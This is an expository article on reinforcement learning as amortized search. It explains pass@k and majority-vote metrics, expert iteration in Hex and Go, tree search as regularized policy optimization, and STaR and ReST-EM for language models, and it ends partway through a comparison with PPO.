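# Reinforcement learning as amortized search: training a model to give in one sample what sampling and selection would find

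## How training can replace repeated sampling

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. When the model is a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, it usually writes several responses to the same question. Some procedure picks out the good ones, and training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make similar responses more likely. Self-training works the same way but without outside feedback, so the procedure has to pick out the good responses using only the model's own outputs.

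Sampling several responses and picking one also helps without any training. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors over several wrong answers. If we sample a few dozen responses and return the most common answer, that answer will almost always be correct. But every question then requires a few dozen responses instead of one.

Developers can do this search during training instead of repeating it for every new question. They run the search once on many questions and train the model on the selected responses. They then draw a single response per question, hoping it is about as good as what the search would have returned. This is called *amortized search*, by analogy with spreading a large expense over the years in which it brings a return. Dai and Du (2026) describe the fine-tuning of language models in these terms in *An Energy-Based Perspective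 on Machine Learning*, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) do the same for self-training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Researchers had earlier used the idea in game-playing programs, training networks to imitate a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves.

### Policies, samples and selectors

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. It writes a response by drawing from that distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model viewed as such a distribution is called a *policy*. In a board game, the policy assigns probabilities to moves, given a position. The *base model* is the policy before the training under discussion, and it has often already had a good deal of training beyond learning to predict text.

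A *sample* is one complete response. In mathematics it usually contains a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and many different chains can end in the same answer. The probability of an answer $a$ is therefore a sum over responses:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ ending in } a} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The answer with the highest total probability is the *mode*. It can differ from the answer in the single most probable response, because a wrong answer may have one very probable derivation while the correct answer has dozens of less probable ones whose probabilities add up to more.

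A *selector* is whatever picks among the samples. A checker compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs a program against tests. A majority vote takes the most frequent final answer and needs no reference. With more samples, it converges on the model's most probable final answer. A tree search scores unfinished attempts and extends the promising ones. The model's own likelihood can also be used to select, as when Huang and colleagues draw $N$ responses and keep the one the base model assigns the highest probability.

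Selecting by the model's own likelihood adds no outside information about correctness, but Huang and colleagues argue that it offers a computational gain. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, while finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every input. A policy can therefore assign higher probability to good responses even though single samples rarely show this, and search can find those responses. Voting similarly uses many samples to estimate the base policy's most probable answer, which a single sample can't identify.

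### Pass@1, pass@k and maj@k

*Pass@1*, or single-sample accuracy, is the probability that one sampled response is correct, averaged over problems. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. *Maj@k*, or majority-vote accuracy, is the share for which the most frequent final answer among *k* samples is correct. When *k* = 1, all three are equal on average.

If one sample solves a problem with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ samples solves it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, regardless of how the policy distributes its errors. That distribution matters a great deal when the answer is chosen by vote, because the correct answer needs a plurality, and the number of votes this takes depends on how the remaining votes are split among wrong answers. For example, a correct answer with probability 0.40 beats four wrong answers at 0.15 each but loses to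 a single wrong answer at 0.60. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) makes this difference explicit in deriving training objectives for both selection methods.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k responses is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to probe which problems a model can solve at all, and states explicitly that it does not measure practical use. Someone who has 64 responses, one of them correct, cannot tell which one it is without a checker. Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability in mathematics, where a faulty derivation sometimes reaches the right answer.

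The measures can be used together to distinguish an unreliable model from an incapable one. In *MEMENTO* (2026), researchers trained models to summarize their reasoning as they go and drop the full text from memory. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, pass@1 on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 66.8% to 57.3%. Pass@64 did not fall (90.0%, against 86.7% for the original model), and a vote over three samples was enough to regain the lost accuracy. So the model could still solve the problems, but less consistently. Reinforcement learning with a checker then brought pass@1 back to 64.9%, close to the accuracy of the three-sample vote. *MEMENTO* attributes the lower pass@1 to correct answers that the model could still produce but that were not its most likely answers. The success of voting suggests that on many of the problems the correct answer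 was the most likely one, but not likely enough for a single sample to be dependable.

### The loop, and when it pays

The training loop samples several responses to each of many prompts, lets the selector choose, and trains the policy to make the chosen responses more probable. Huang and colleagues write out its plainest form. There are $n$ prompts and $N$ samples for each; the selector keeps one response $y_i^*$ for each prompt $x_i$; and supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method of training a model to reproduce given text, looks for the policy that maximizes

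$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i^* \mid x_i).$$

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected responses. Each response gets a reward of 1 or 0. A *gold reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer or passes a reliable check. A *majority-vote reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the most frequent answer among the model's own samples. Training with gold rewards that a program computes is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the differences are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. *SeRL* (Fang,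 Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore discards prompts on which the model's samples agree too much or too little.

Developers usually repeat the cycle of sampling, selection and training many times. As Dai and Du note, one round of training on the best of $N$ samples makes the policy only as good as the best of $N$ from the base model. The next round starts its search by sampling from this improved policy. In *expert iteration*, search improves on the policy, the policy learns to imitate the result, and the new policy guides the next search.

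Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how many questions will follow. Suppose training uses up $T$ samples and afterwards one sample does the work of $k$. Each later query saves $k-1$ samples, so the training has paid for itself after about

$$\frac{T}{k-1}$$

queries. The figure leaves aside the cost of gradient steps, the weight updates themselves, so the real break-even point comes somewhat later.

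Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with majority-vote rewards on 256 problems per step, with 16 responses to each. Twenty steps use 81,920 samples. On the hardest problems of MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, pass@1 rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, which is between the base model's accuracy when voting over four samples (29.2%) and over 16 (44.3%). So $k$, the number of base-model samples that one sample from the trained model replaces, is somewhere between 4 and 16 on such problems, and training saves as many samples as it used after roughly 5,500 to 27,000 queries. If one sample had matched a 64-sample vote, this would have taken about 1,300 queries. A public chatbot would reach break-even quickly, but someone with 500 problems to solve would do better to sample and vote.

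Search at query time can switch to a new checker at once, as Dai and Du observe, whereas a trained policy needs retraining. Replacing search with training mostly reduces computation rather than waiting time. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) counts all the tokens a method generates separately from the tokens along the path to the final answer, which it uses as a proxy for waiting time. Samples drawn in parallel multiply the total but barely lengthen the wait. The trained model's single response may still be many pages long. Huang and colleagues distinguish the parallel work of drawing many samples, which training can absorb, from the serial work of a chain of thought, which it cannot, according to theoretical results they cite.

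### Three problems, three zones

A small invented example shows what each selector has to work with. A base model faces three problems.

- On Problem A it gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.15.
- On Problem B it gives the correct answer with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.50, and scatters the remaining 0.20 over many others.
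- On Problem C it never gives the correct answer.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.233 |
| pass@8 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.64 |
| maj@k as k grows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| pass@k as k grows | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

Voting helps on A and hurts on B, but it takes a fair number of samples to do either. With three samples and ties broken at random, the vote is right 46% of the time on A and 29% on B, and the result on B is hardly different from that of a single sample. With 64 samples, the vote is right about 99% of the time on A and about 3% on B.

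On problem A, the model gives the correct answer more often than any other, so a majority vote selects it. On problem B, the model regularly gives the correct answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often, so the vote selects the wrong one. On problem C, the correct answer does not appear among the samples.

Which problems fall in the unsampled zone depends on the sampling budget. Yue and colleagues remark that with an astronomically large *k*, even a model choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, but training depends on whether one turns up within the budget. If a correct answer has a probability of one in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 responses will contain it, and for most purposes the problem is no different from C.

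### What a vote and a checker can each teach

Suppose first that the model learns each problem alone, as if it had a separate set of adjustable probabilities for each. Suppose also that ten samples from Problem B match its probabilities exactly: three correct, five with the favoured wrong answer, and two with other wrong answers. Under the majority-vote reward, the group average is 0.5. The five responses with the favoured wrong answer score +0.5 and the three correct ones score −0.5, so the update makes the correct answer rarer. Under the gold reward, the same ten samples average 0.3. The correct responses score +0.7 and the other seven score −0.3, so the update makes the correct answer more common.

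On Problem A, the majority-vote reward matches the gold reward whenever the correct answer wins the vote, because it then rewards exactly the responses a checker would pass. On Problem C, every gold reward is 0, so training on gold rewards doesn't change the model, while training on the majority-vote reward makes the most common wrong answer more likely.

Repetition compounds these pushes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses vote training on a single question in which every answer has its own adjustable score. It proves that the most probable answer gains on all the others in expectation, so only an answer that starts close behind has a realistic chance of overtaking it by luck. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also proves that vote-trained policies converge to the answer that was most probable at the start. If vote training on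 the three problems runs to convergence, pass@1 rises to 1 on A, falls from 0.3 to 0 on B and stays at 0 on C. Mean pass@1 rises from 0.233 to 1/3, which is the base model's maj@k for large *k*.

A checker can also raise the success rate on B to 1, which brings the mean to 2/3, the limit of pass@k. But it can select a correct response only if the model samples one. Dai and Du note that if a program draws responses until the checker accepts one, the expected number of draws is $1/p$. This is 2.5 for A and about 3.3 for B, but there is no finite number for C. With a fixed budget of eight samples per problem, the training set would receive on average 3.2 correct responses to A, 2.4 to B and none to C, so it would be weighted towards problems the model already solves more often. Huang and colleagues prove a related limit for selection by likelihood. In the worst case, the number of samples that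 any such method needs grows with the inverse of the base model's probability of producing the target response.

No selector can find the correct answer to problem C from C's samples alone. If the model starts to solve C after training, it must have learned something useful from other problems, perhaps to use a technique more reliably on A or to check its arithmetic. This can happen because the same weights produce every response, so an update made for one problem changes the answers to others. B also depends on this transfer when the only selector is a vote. Wilson and colleagues argue that a vote on a fixed prompt can only return the most common answer and adds no information about correctness, so correcting a wrong majority requires information from other problems.

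### Does the trained model stop at the vote?

Fang and colleagues say one purpose of their majority-vote training is for a single response to reach the model's maj@N. If each problem were learned alone, that would also be the most such training could eventually achieve. The question is whether trained pass@1 stops at the base model's maj@k or exceeds it, and how this depends on the selector.

Averages alone can mislead. A run that raised the success rate on A to 1 and left B at 0.30 would reach a mean of 0.433, above the base model's vote, without having learned anything about B. A run that raised A only to 0.70 would average exactly 1/3 and appear to have learned to match the vote, though it would still fail on A three times in ten. The choice of *k* also matters, since a trained model may beat a vote over four samples and lose to one over 16. The most telling evidence comes from individual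 problems that the base model's vote got wrong, even over many samples, and that the trained model now usually gets right in a single answer.

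## Hex and Go: a network trained to imitate tree search

Board games are convenient for studying amortized search because the policy and the search can play each other. A single sample corresponds to the move a neural network proposes after one forward pass on the position. A program that runs a longer tree search usually plays better.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, using a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top edge of the board to the bottom, the other the left edge to the right, and exactly one of them must succeed.

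The neural network is the *apprentice* and the tree search is the *expert*. One round of the loop has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favoured.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict those records.
4. The new apprentice goes inside the tree search as a guide, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

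### One search, in small numbers

The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of positions by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't yet contain. It adds that position and estimates who is winning there. The first Hex experts got this estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. The search then uses the estimate to update two numbers for each move along the path, the count of simulations that have visited it and their average result. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

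Everything depends on how a simulation chooses its path. AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program from DeepMind, picks at each step the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result so far, $P(a)$ is the probability the network gives the move (its *prior*), $N(a)$ is the visit count, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. The Hex program used a slightly different formula that also combined $Q$, $P$ and $N$.

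Suppose there are three legal moves, $c = 1$, and results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every simulation through a given move returns the same result and an untried move counts as 0.

| Move | Prior | Result of each simulation | Visits after 20 simulations | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.75 |
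| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three simulations go to A, which has the highest prior. By then A's score has dropped to 0.46, while B's has risen to 0.52 only because B is still untried. The fourth simulation goes to B and returns 0.6, and the next eight also go to B. After that, only an occasional simulation goes to A.

The visit shares become the network's training target. Soemers, Piette and Browne (2019), in *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games*, give the update for a simple linear apprentice as the gap between the network's probability and the target. Here the gaps are 0.35 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.45 for B, and training pushes A and C down and B up in proportion to them.

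A majority vote over moves sampled from this network would have returned A. The search returned B because its simulations provided information about each move's consequences that wasn't in the network's move probabilities.

If the network learned the target perfectly and the search ran again with the same results, 19 of the 20 simulations would go to B. The search would never try C again, because C's prior would now be zero. That would be a serious problem if C were a very strong move that the network had underrated. The Hex formula avoids this by trying every move from the current position at least once, and AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors of those moves.

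### From one imitation to a loop

Before using a network to guide the search, Anthony and colleagues tested how well one could imitate a tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. They trained one network to predict the move the search chose and another to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. Both networks failed to predict the chosen move 47–48% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 points of Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equally good, so training penalizes the network little for confusing them and puts more emphasis on positions where the choice matters.

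After training on three further batches of 100,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, a difference from even that could be due to chance. One evaluation of the network now played about as well as a search of 10,000 simulations. An earlier attempt on Atari games, which the Hex paper cites, had performed much worse than the search it imitated, even with 800,000 examples.

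Generating the training set took roughly 400,000 searches, and each move the network later plays saves one, so by the previous section's formula it breaks even after about 400,000 moves. The researchers also used the network as a prior inside the tree search. With the same number of simulations, the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. The network made each search take about twice as long, but a plain search with twice the simulations beat the original in only 56% of games.

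That jump lets the loop surpass the strength of the first search. The next apprentice copies a much stronger search, and the cycle repeats. In the longer Hex runs, later apprentices playing without any search comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

The researchers also used a value network, which estimates the probability of winning from a position. A prior narrows the search to fewer moves, and a value estimate lets it stop sooner instead of relying on random play to the end of the game. Training a value network takes many independent games, so they added it only after collecting about 550,000 positions. The experts then improved substantially, and the apprentices improved soon after.

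### Results on Hex

The natural alternative to expert iteration is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The network plays whole games without lookahead, and training makes the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's less probable. Anthony and colleagues started both methods from the same imitation-trained network and used no value network in either. Over five training runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved at every iteration, with little variation between runs. Anthony and colleagues suggest that search helps because it covers several replies to each move, which keeps the resulting plans from overfitting to the current opponent. But the comparison measures time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on random playouts inside the tree search.

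They also played the full program, with search, against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009, using hand-built routines that prove certain moves inferior. Expert iteration started with only the rules. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 75.3% of games when MoHex used the same number and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex took four seconds per move, more than six times as long as expert iteration took.

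MoHex 2.0 was already about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board, but it was not available for comparison. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues later beat it on 9×9 by 375 games to 273 in *Policy Gradient Search* (2019). Their expert briefly retrained part of the network on simulated continuations of the current position instead of building a tree, then discarded the changes after the game. So the loop needs a procedure that reliably plays better than the network alone, but that procedure doesn't have to be a tree search.

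The quality of the search used as the expert matters more than a single match suggests. When each method was used once with the same network, tree search was only about 20 Elo stronger than the treeless search, which was about 65 Elo stronger than simulations that never adapt. After a full training run with each method as the expert, the differences between the raw networks had compounded, and the networks trained on tree search were clearly the strongest.

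### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed the same loop and applied it to Go. Anthony and colleagues estimate that DeepMind used roughly 100,000 times as much training computation as the Hex experiments. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and saw no human games. A single network takes in the board and returns move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, its estimate of the eventual result. The search uses $v$ in place of random playouts. In self-play, every move comes from a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

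Training then minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, $\pi$ is the distribution of visits from the search, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the search. In the three-move example it starts at 1.03 and falls to 0.56 if the network matches the visit shares exactly. The last term discourages large weights (its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the search formula).

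DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher. This is true of the moves, since the program's own search provides the targets. But the results $z$ come from the rules of Go, which are outside the network, so finished games will show when the value estimates are wrong.

After 36 hours of training, the first version was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated this network with and without search, alongside earlier programs. The programs with search had five seconds per move, and the raw network played its most probable move.

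| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, plus human games and features) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

The bottom two rows show how much the network had learned from search. AlphaGo Fan, which used tree search on 176 GPUs, had beaten the European champion. The raw network, evaluating each position once, was rated only 89 points lower and would be expected to win nearly four in ten games against it. The raw network was also much stronger than the first search in its own training, which relied on a randomly initialized network.

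Yet the same network was rated 2,130 points higher with search. Taken literally, that gap implies odds of more than 100,000 to one, which no match could measure, so such ratings are inferred from games against opponents of intermediate strength. Even so, a single evaluation clearly lacked most of the final program's strength.

AlphaZero simplified AlphaGo Zero's training method and extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had let a new network generate games only after it won at least 55% of an evaluation match against the current best. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this test and updated one network continually. They also changed the value target from the probability of winning to the expected result, because chess and shogi allow draws. In 100-game matches at a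 minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Its network evidently played a large part in selecting which positions to examine. But AlphaZero still got stronger with more thinking time, and it gained more from the extra time than Stockfish did.

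### Why search still helps a trained network

On Hex, tree search added less to the network's play as training moved the results of search into the weights. Anthony and colleagues took networks from three stages of one training run and measured how much an 800-simulation tree search improved each. It added 481 Elo near the start, 244 about halfway through, and 171 at the end. The Elo scales differ slightly between the three tournaments, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. A decline is to be expected, because search could not improve a network that already played perfectly.

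Search helps a trained network more on a larger board. The 2019 experiments also trained networks with an AlphaZero-style loop, and search added 123 Elo to the final 9×9 network and 269 Elo to the final 13×13 network.

Part of the reason is that the network has to cover every position with the same weights and a fixed amount of computation. The search can spend thousands of evaluations on the current position, following the exact rules of the game, so it can find that a usually good move loses here to a particular reply.

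Much of this work is also serial. Each simulation depends on the results of those before it, and a line of play can be many moves deep. So tree search seems to include some of the serial work that training can't absorb. Ladders in Go, forced capture sequences that can run across the whole board, may be an example. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

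Every improvement to the apprentice network also improves the search that uses it, so the network without search can become stronger than any earlier search and still be weaker than the current one.

### Tree search as regularized policy optimization

So far the search formula has looked like a handy rule of thumb. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Among all distributions $y$ over moves, visit shares come close to the one that maximizes

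$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

The first term is the expected result of playing from $y$. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's prior $P$, given by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of legal moves. The penalty's weight shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a short search stays close to the prior, while a long one relies mostly on its simulation results.

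The problem has an exact solution:

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three-move example, with 20 simulations, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.19 and $\alpha$ about 0.68. The exact solution gives A 0.24, B 0.73 and C 0.03. The visit shares were 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

Visit shares and the exact solution differ most for moves the search hasn't tried. C has no visits after 20 simulations and would still have none after 40, so a network trained on visit shares learns to rule it out. The exact solution still gives C some probability, in proportion to its prior. It also changes as soon as a simulation finds a strong move, while visit shares need many more simulations to catch up.

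This suggests that the exact solution should be the better training target when searches are short. Grill and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with MuZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. With five simulations per move, replacing visit counts with the exact solution gave much better play, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. With 50 simulations, the gain was smaller and came from using the exact solution to choose paths inside the search, while changing the training target made no noticeable difference.

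This analysis puts tree search in the same family as many policy-gradient methods, which also raise expected reward while limiting the change from the current policy. The main difference is that tree search estimates $Q$ by looking ahead from the current position instead of averaging the outcomes of complete games. The analysis also helps explain why a short search gives almost no weight to moves to which the network assigns near-zero probability, however good they are.

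### Board-game searches as text for language models

Networks trained this way specialize in one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that an AlphaZero network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well, even though the same algorithm trains networks for all three games. Could a language model learn something more general from the same kind of search?

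In September 2026, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues tried this in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained AlphaZero-style search programs on four small games: Connect Four, a simplified Othello, the domino game Domineering, and Tic-Tac-Chess, which is tic-tac-toe with moving pieces. Each program then searched many positions with 50 simulations per move. Software turned each search into a short text that named the chosen move, sometimes compared it with the most visited alternative, and sometimes followed one reply by the opponent. The software first replayed every line on the board and discarded anything that broke the rules. A fifth of the examples asked simpler questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

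The researchers compared two ways of training on this material. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the text. In the second, *on-policy self-distillation*, the model writes a response without seeing the search. A frozen teacher processes the same response with the search text in its context, and the model trains to match the teacher's probability for each next token. As a control, they repeated the second method with moves and short explanations from a simple rule-based player that does no search.

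They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. None of the training examples contained mathematics problems.

| Mean score on six mathematics benchmarks | Before training | Fine-tuning on search text | Self-distillation, rule-based player | Self-distillation, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
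| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but the control, which used no search, reached 33.9. Search therefore accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained, and even those may reflect the richer explanations in the search text rather than better moves.

They are also within the range that ordinary tuning can produce. In a separate series of runs with the same model and data, Molfetta and colleagues raised the mean from 31.9 to 34.5 just by lowering the learning rate. (Those runs used a different evaluation setup, so only the differences are comparable with the table.) Training on more varied games (many rule variants of five games) helped by a similar amount, bringing the mean to 39.2.

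The other models gained much less. Qwen3-8B improved by about three points with thinking turned off, but the control gained nearly as much. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B showed essentially no improvement. Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve under self-distillation. The simplest explanation is that a base model can gain a lot from any training that teaches it to work through a problem and put a final answer in the required format, and that more heavily trained models have already learned this.

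The evidence for search is a little better in games themselves. On 15 games outside the training set, Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 15% to 45%, compared with 35% for the control. Some of this gain came from making fewer illegal moves, which count as failures, and one of the 15 games, 6×6 Othello, closely resembles a training game.

The mathematics gain is a case of transfer, not amortized search in the sense of the Hex and Go experiments, because the search was over moves in board games and not over answers to the mathematics problems. The scores are single-sample accuracies, so they don't show whether the trained model scored higher than the base model's majority vote.

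### What games provide and text reasoning lacks

An alternative is to run the Hex loop directly on mathematical reasoning, with steps of an argument in place of moves, but three features of board games make this difficult.

Games have exact rules, so AlphaGo Zero's search can compute the position that follows any sequence of moves, and it never explores an illegal move. Reasoning has no comparable rules unless it is written in a formal language. A step may be subtly invalid, which makes everything the search builds on it unsound.

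Games also offer fewer moves than language does. An empty 9×9 Hex board has 81, so 10,000 simulations allow more than 100 visits to each. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a single solution may take thousands of steps. Anthony and colleagues note that tree search is effective only if simulations revisit the same positions repeatedly, because otherwise each average it stores comes from one visit. A strong prior can reduce the number of serious options, but tree search still treats two chains of reasoning that express the same idea in different words as different positions.

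Scoring a finished game of Go also takes almost no computation, and self-play produces as many finished games as the hardware allows. In mathematics, a checker that compares final answers needs problems with known answers, and it can't evaluate a half-finished solution. It also can't be used when a user asks a new question, whereas the rules of Go still apply during a tournament. A Go program can therefore keep searching after training, while a language model without a checker has to use something like a vote among its samples.

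Researchers can run the loop without tree search by sampling whole solutions, training the model on those that pass a check, and repeating.

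## STaR, ReST-EM and GRPO: training on answers that pass a check

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of this loop for a language model and credited expert iteration as an inspiration. Their model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Their data were questions with known answers but no worked solutions. One round of STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, goes as follows:

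1. The model sees about ten worked examples followed by a question, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer is correct.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The program keeps the new reasoning if it reaches that answer, and removes the hint from the stored prompt.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

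The search considers only one response per question, which the model writes by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step. Without the hint, a question the model never solves would add nothing to the training set. The model more often writes reasoning that leads to the correct answer when it is given that answer in advance.

| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
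| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

CommonsenseQA asks five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. The scores date from 2022, when GPT-J's 72.5% on CommonsenseQA nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Most of the gain came from the basic loop. Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, where they supplied reasoning for 0.5% of the training questions. On those problems, GPT-J apparently could seldom produce reasoning that led to the correct answer, even when the prompt included it.

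The check covers only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass it. On a five-way question, a guess is right one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature (more randomly) instead of giving hints, and got worse models because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning. All the scores are for single answers, so they don't show how STaR compares with a vote among GPT-J's samples.

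### ReST-EM: many samples, few rounds

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and called it ReST-EM. They drew 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems from the APPS benchmark. They gave no hints, because in early trials hints had produced many correct answers with wrong reasoning. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set.

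The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of what produced the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the response that leads to a correct answer. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is correct. For any distribution $q$ over correct responses,

$$\log p \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y)}$$

The expectation step sets $q$ to the current policy restricted to its correct responses, which makes the two sides equal. In practice, this means sampling responses and discarding the incorrect ones. The maximization step trains the policy to imitate $q$, which raises the right-hand side, so $\log p$ can't fall.

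This guarantee covers only the training problems and assumes that both steps are exact. If they were, a second round would be pointless, since $q$ contains only correct responses and a model that imitated it perfectly would never fail on those problems. More rounds can help only if the model learns imperfectly or carries over what it learns to other problems.

On MATH, that benefit was small. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so new samples from an improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one. On APPS, which had only about a third as many training problems, nearly all the gain came in the first round and test performance fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both benchmarks, which suggests overfitting.

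On MATH, the trained model scored 41.9% with a single greedy answer, just below the 44.0% that the base model scored with a vote over 64 samples. Voting raised the trained model's score to 48.8%.

Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human-written ones, using one solution for each of about 5,000 problems. The model's own solutions worked better. Singh and colleagues suggest that these are closer to what the model already tends to write. The result is what one would expect if training mainly makes existing good responses more frequent. The largest gains came on problems the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

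### Expert iteration against PPO

In 2023 the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It trains a second network to predict rewards, uses the predictions as a baseline, and limits how far each update can move the policy. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with a form of expert iteration close to ReST-EM. For expert iteration, they drew 96 samples per question, threw out wrong answers and duplicates, fine-tuned on the rest, and repeated.

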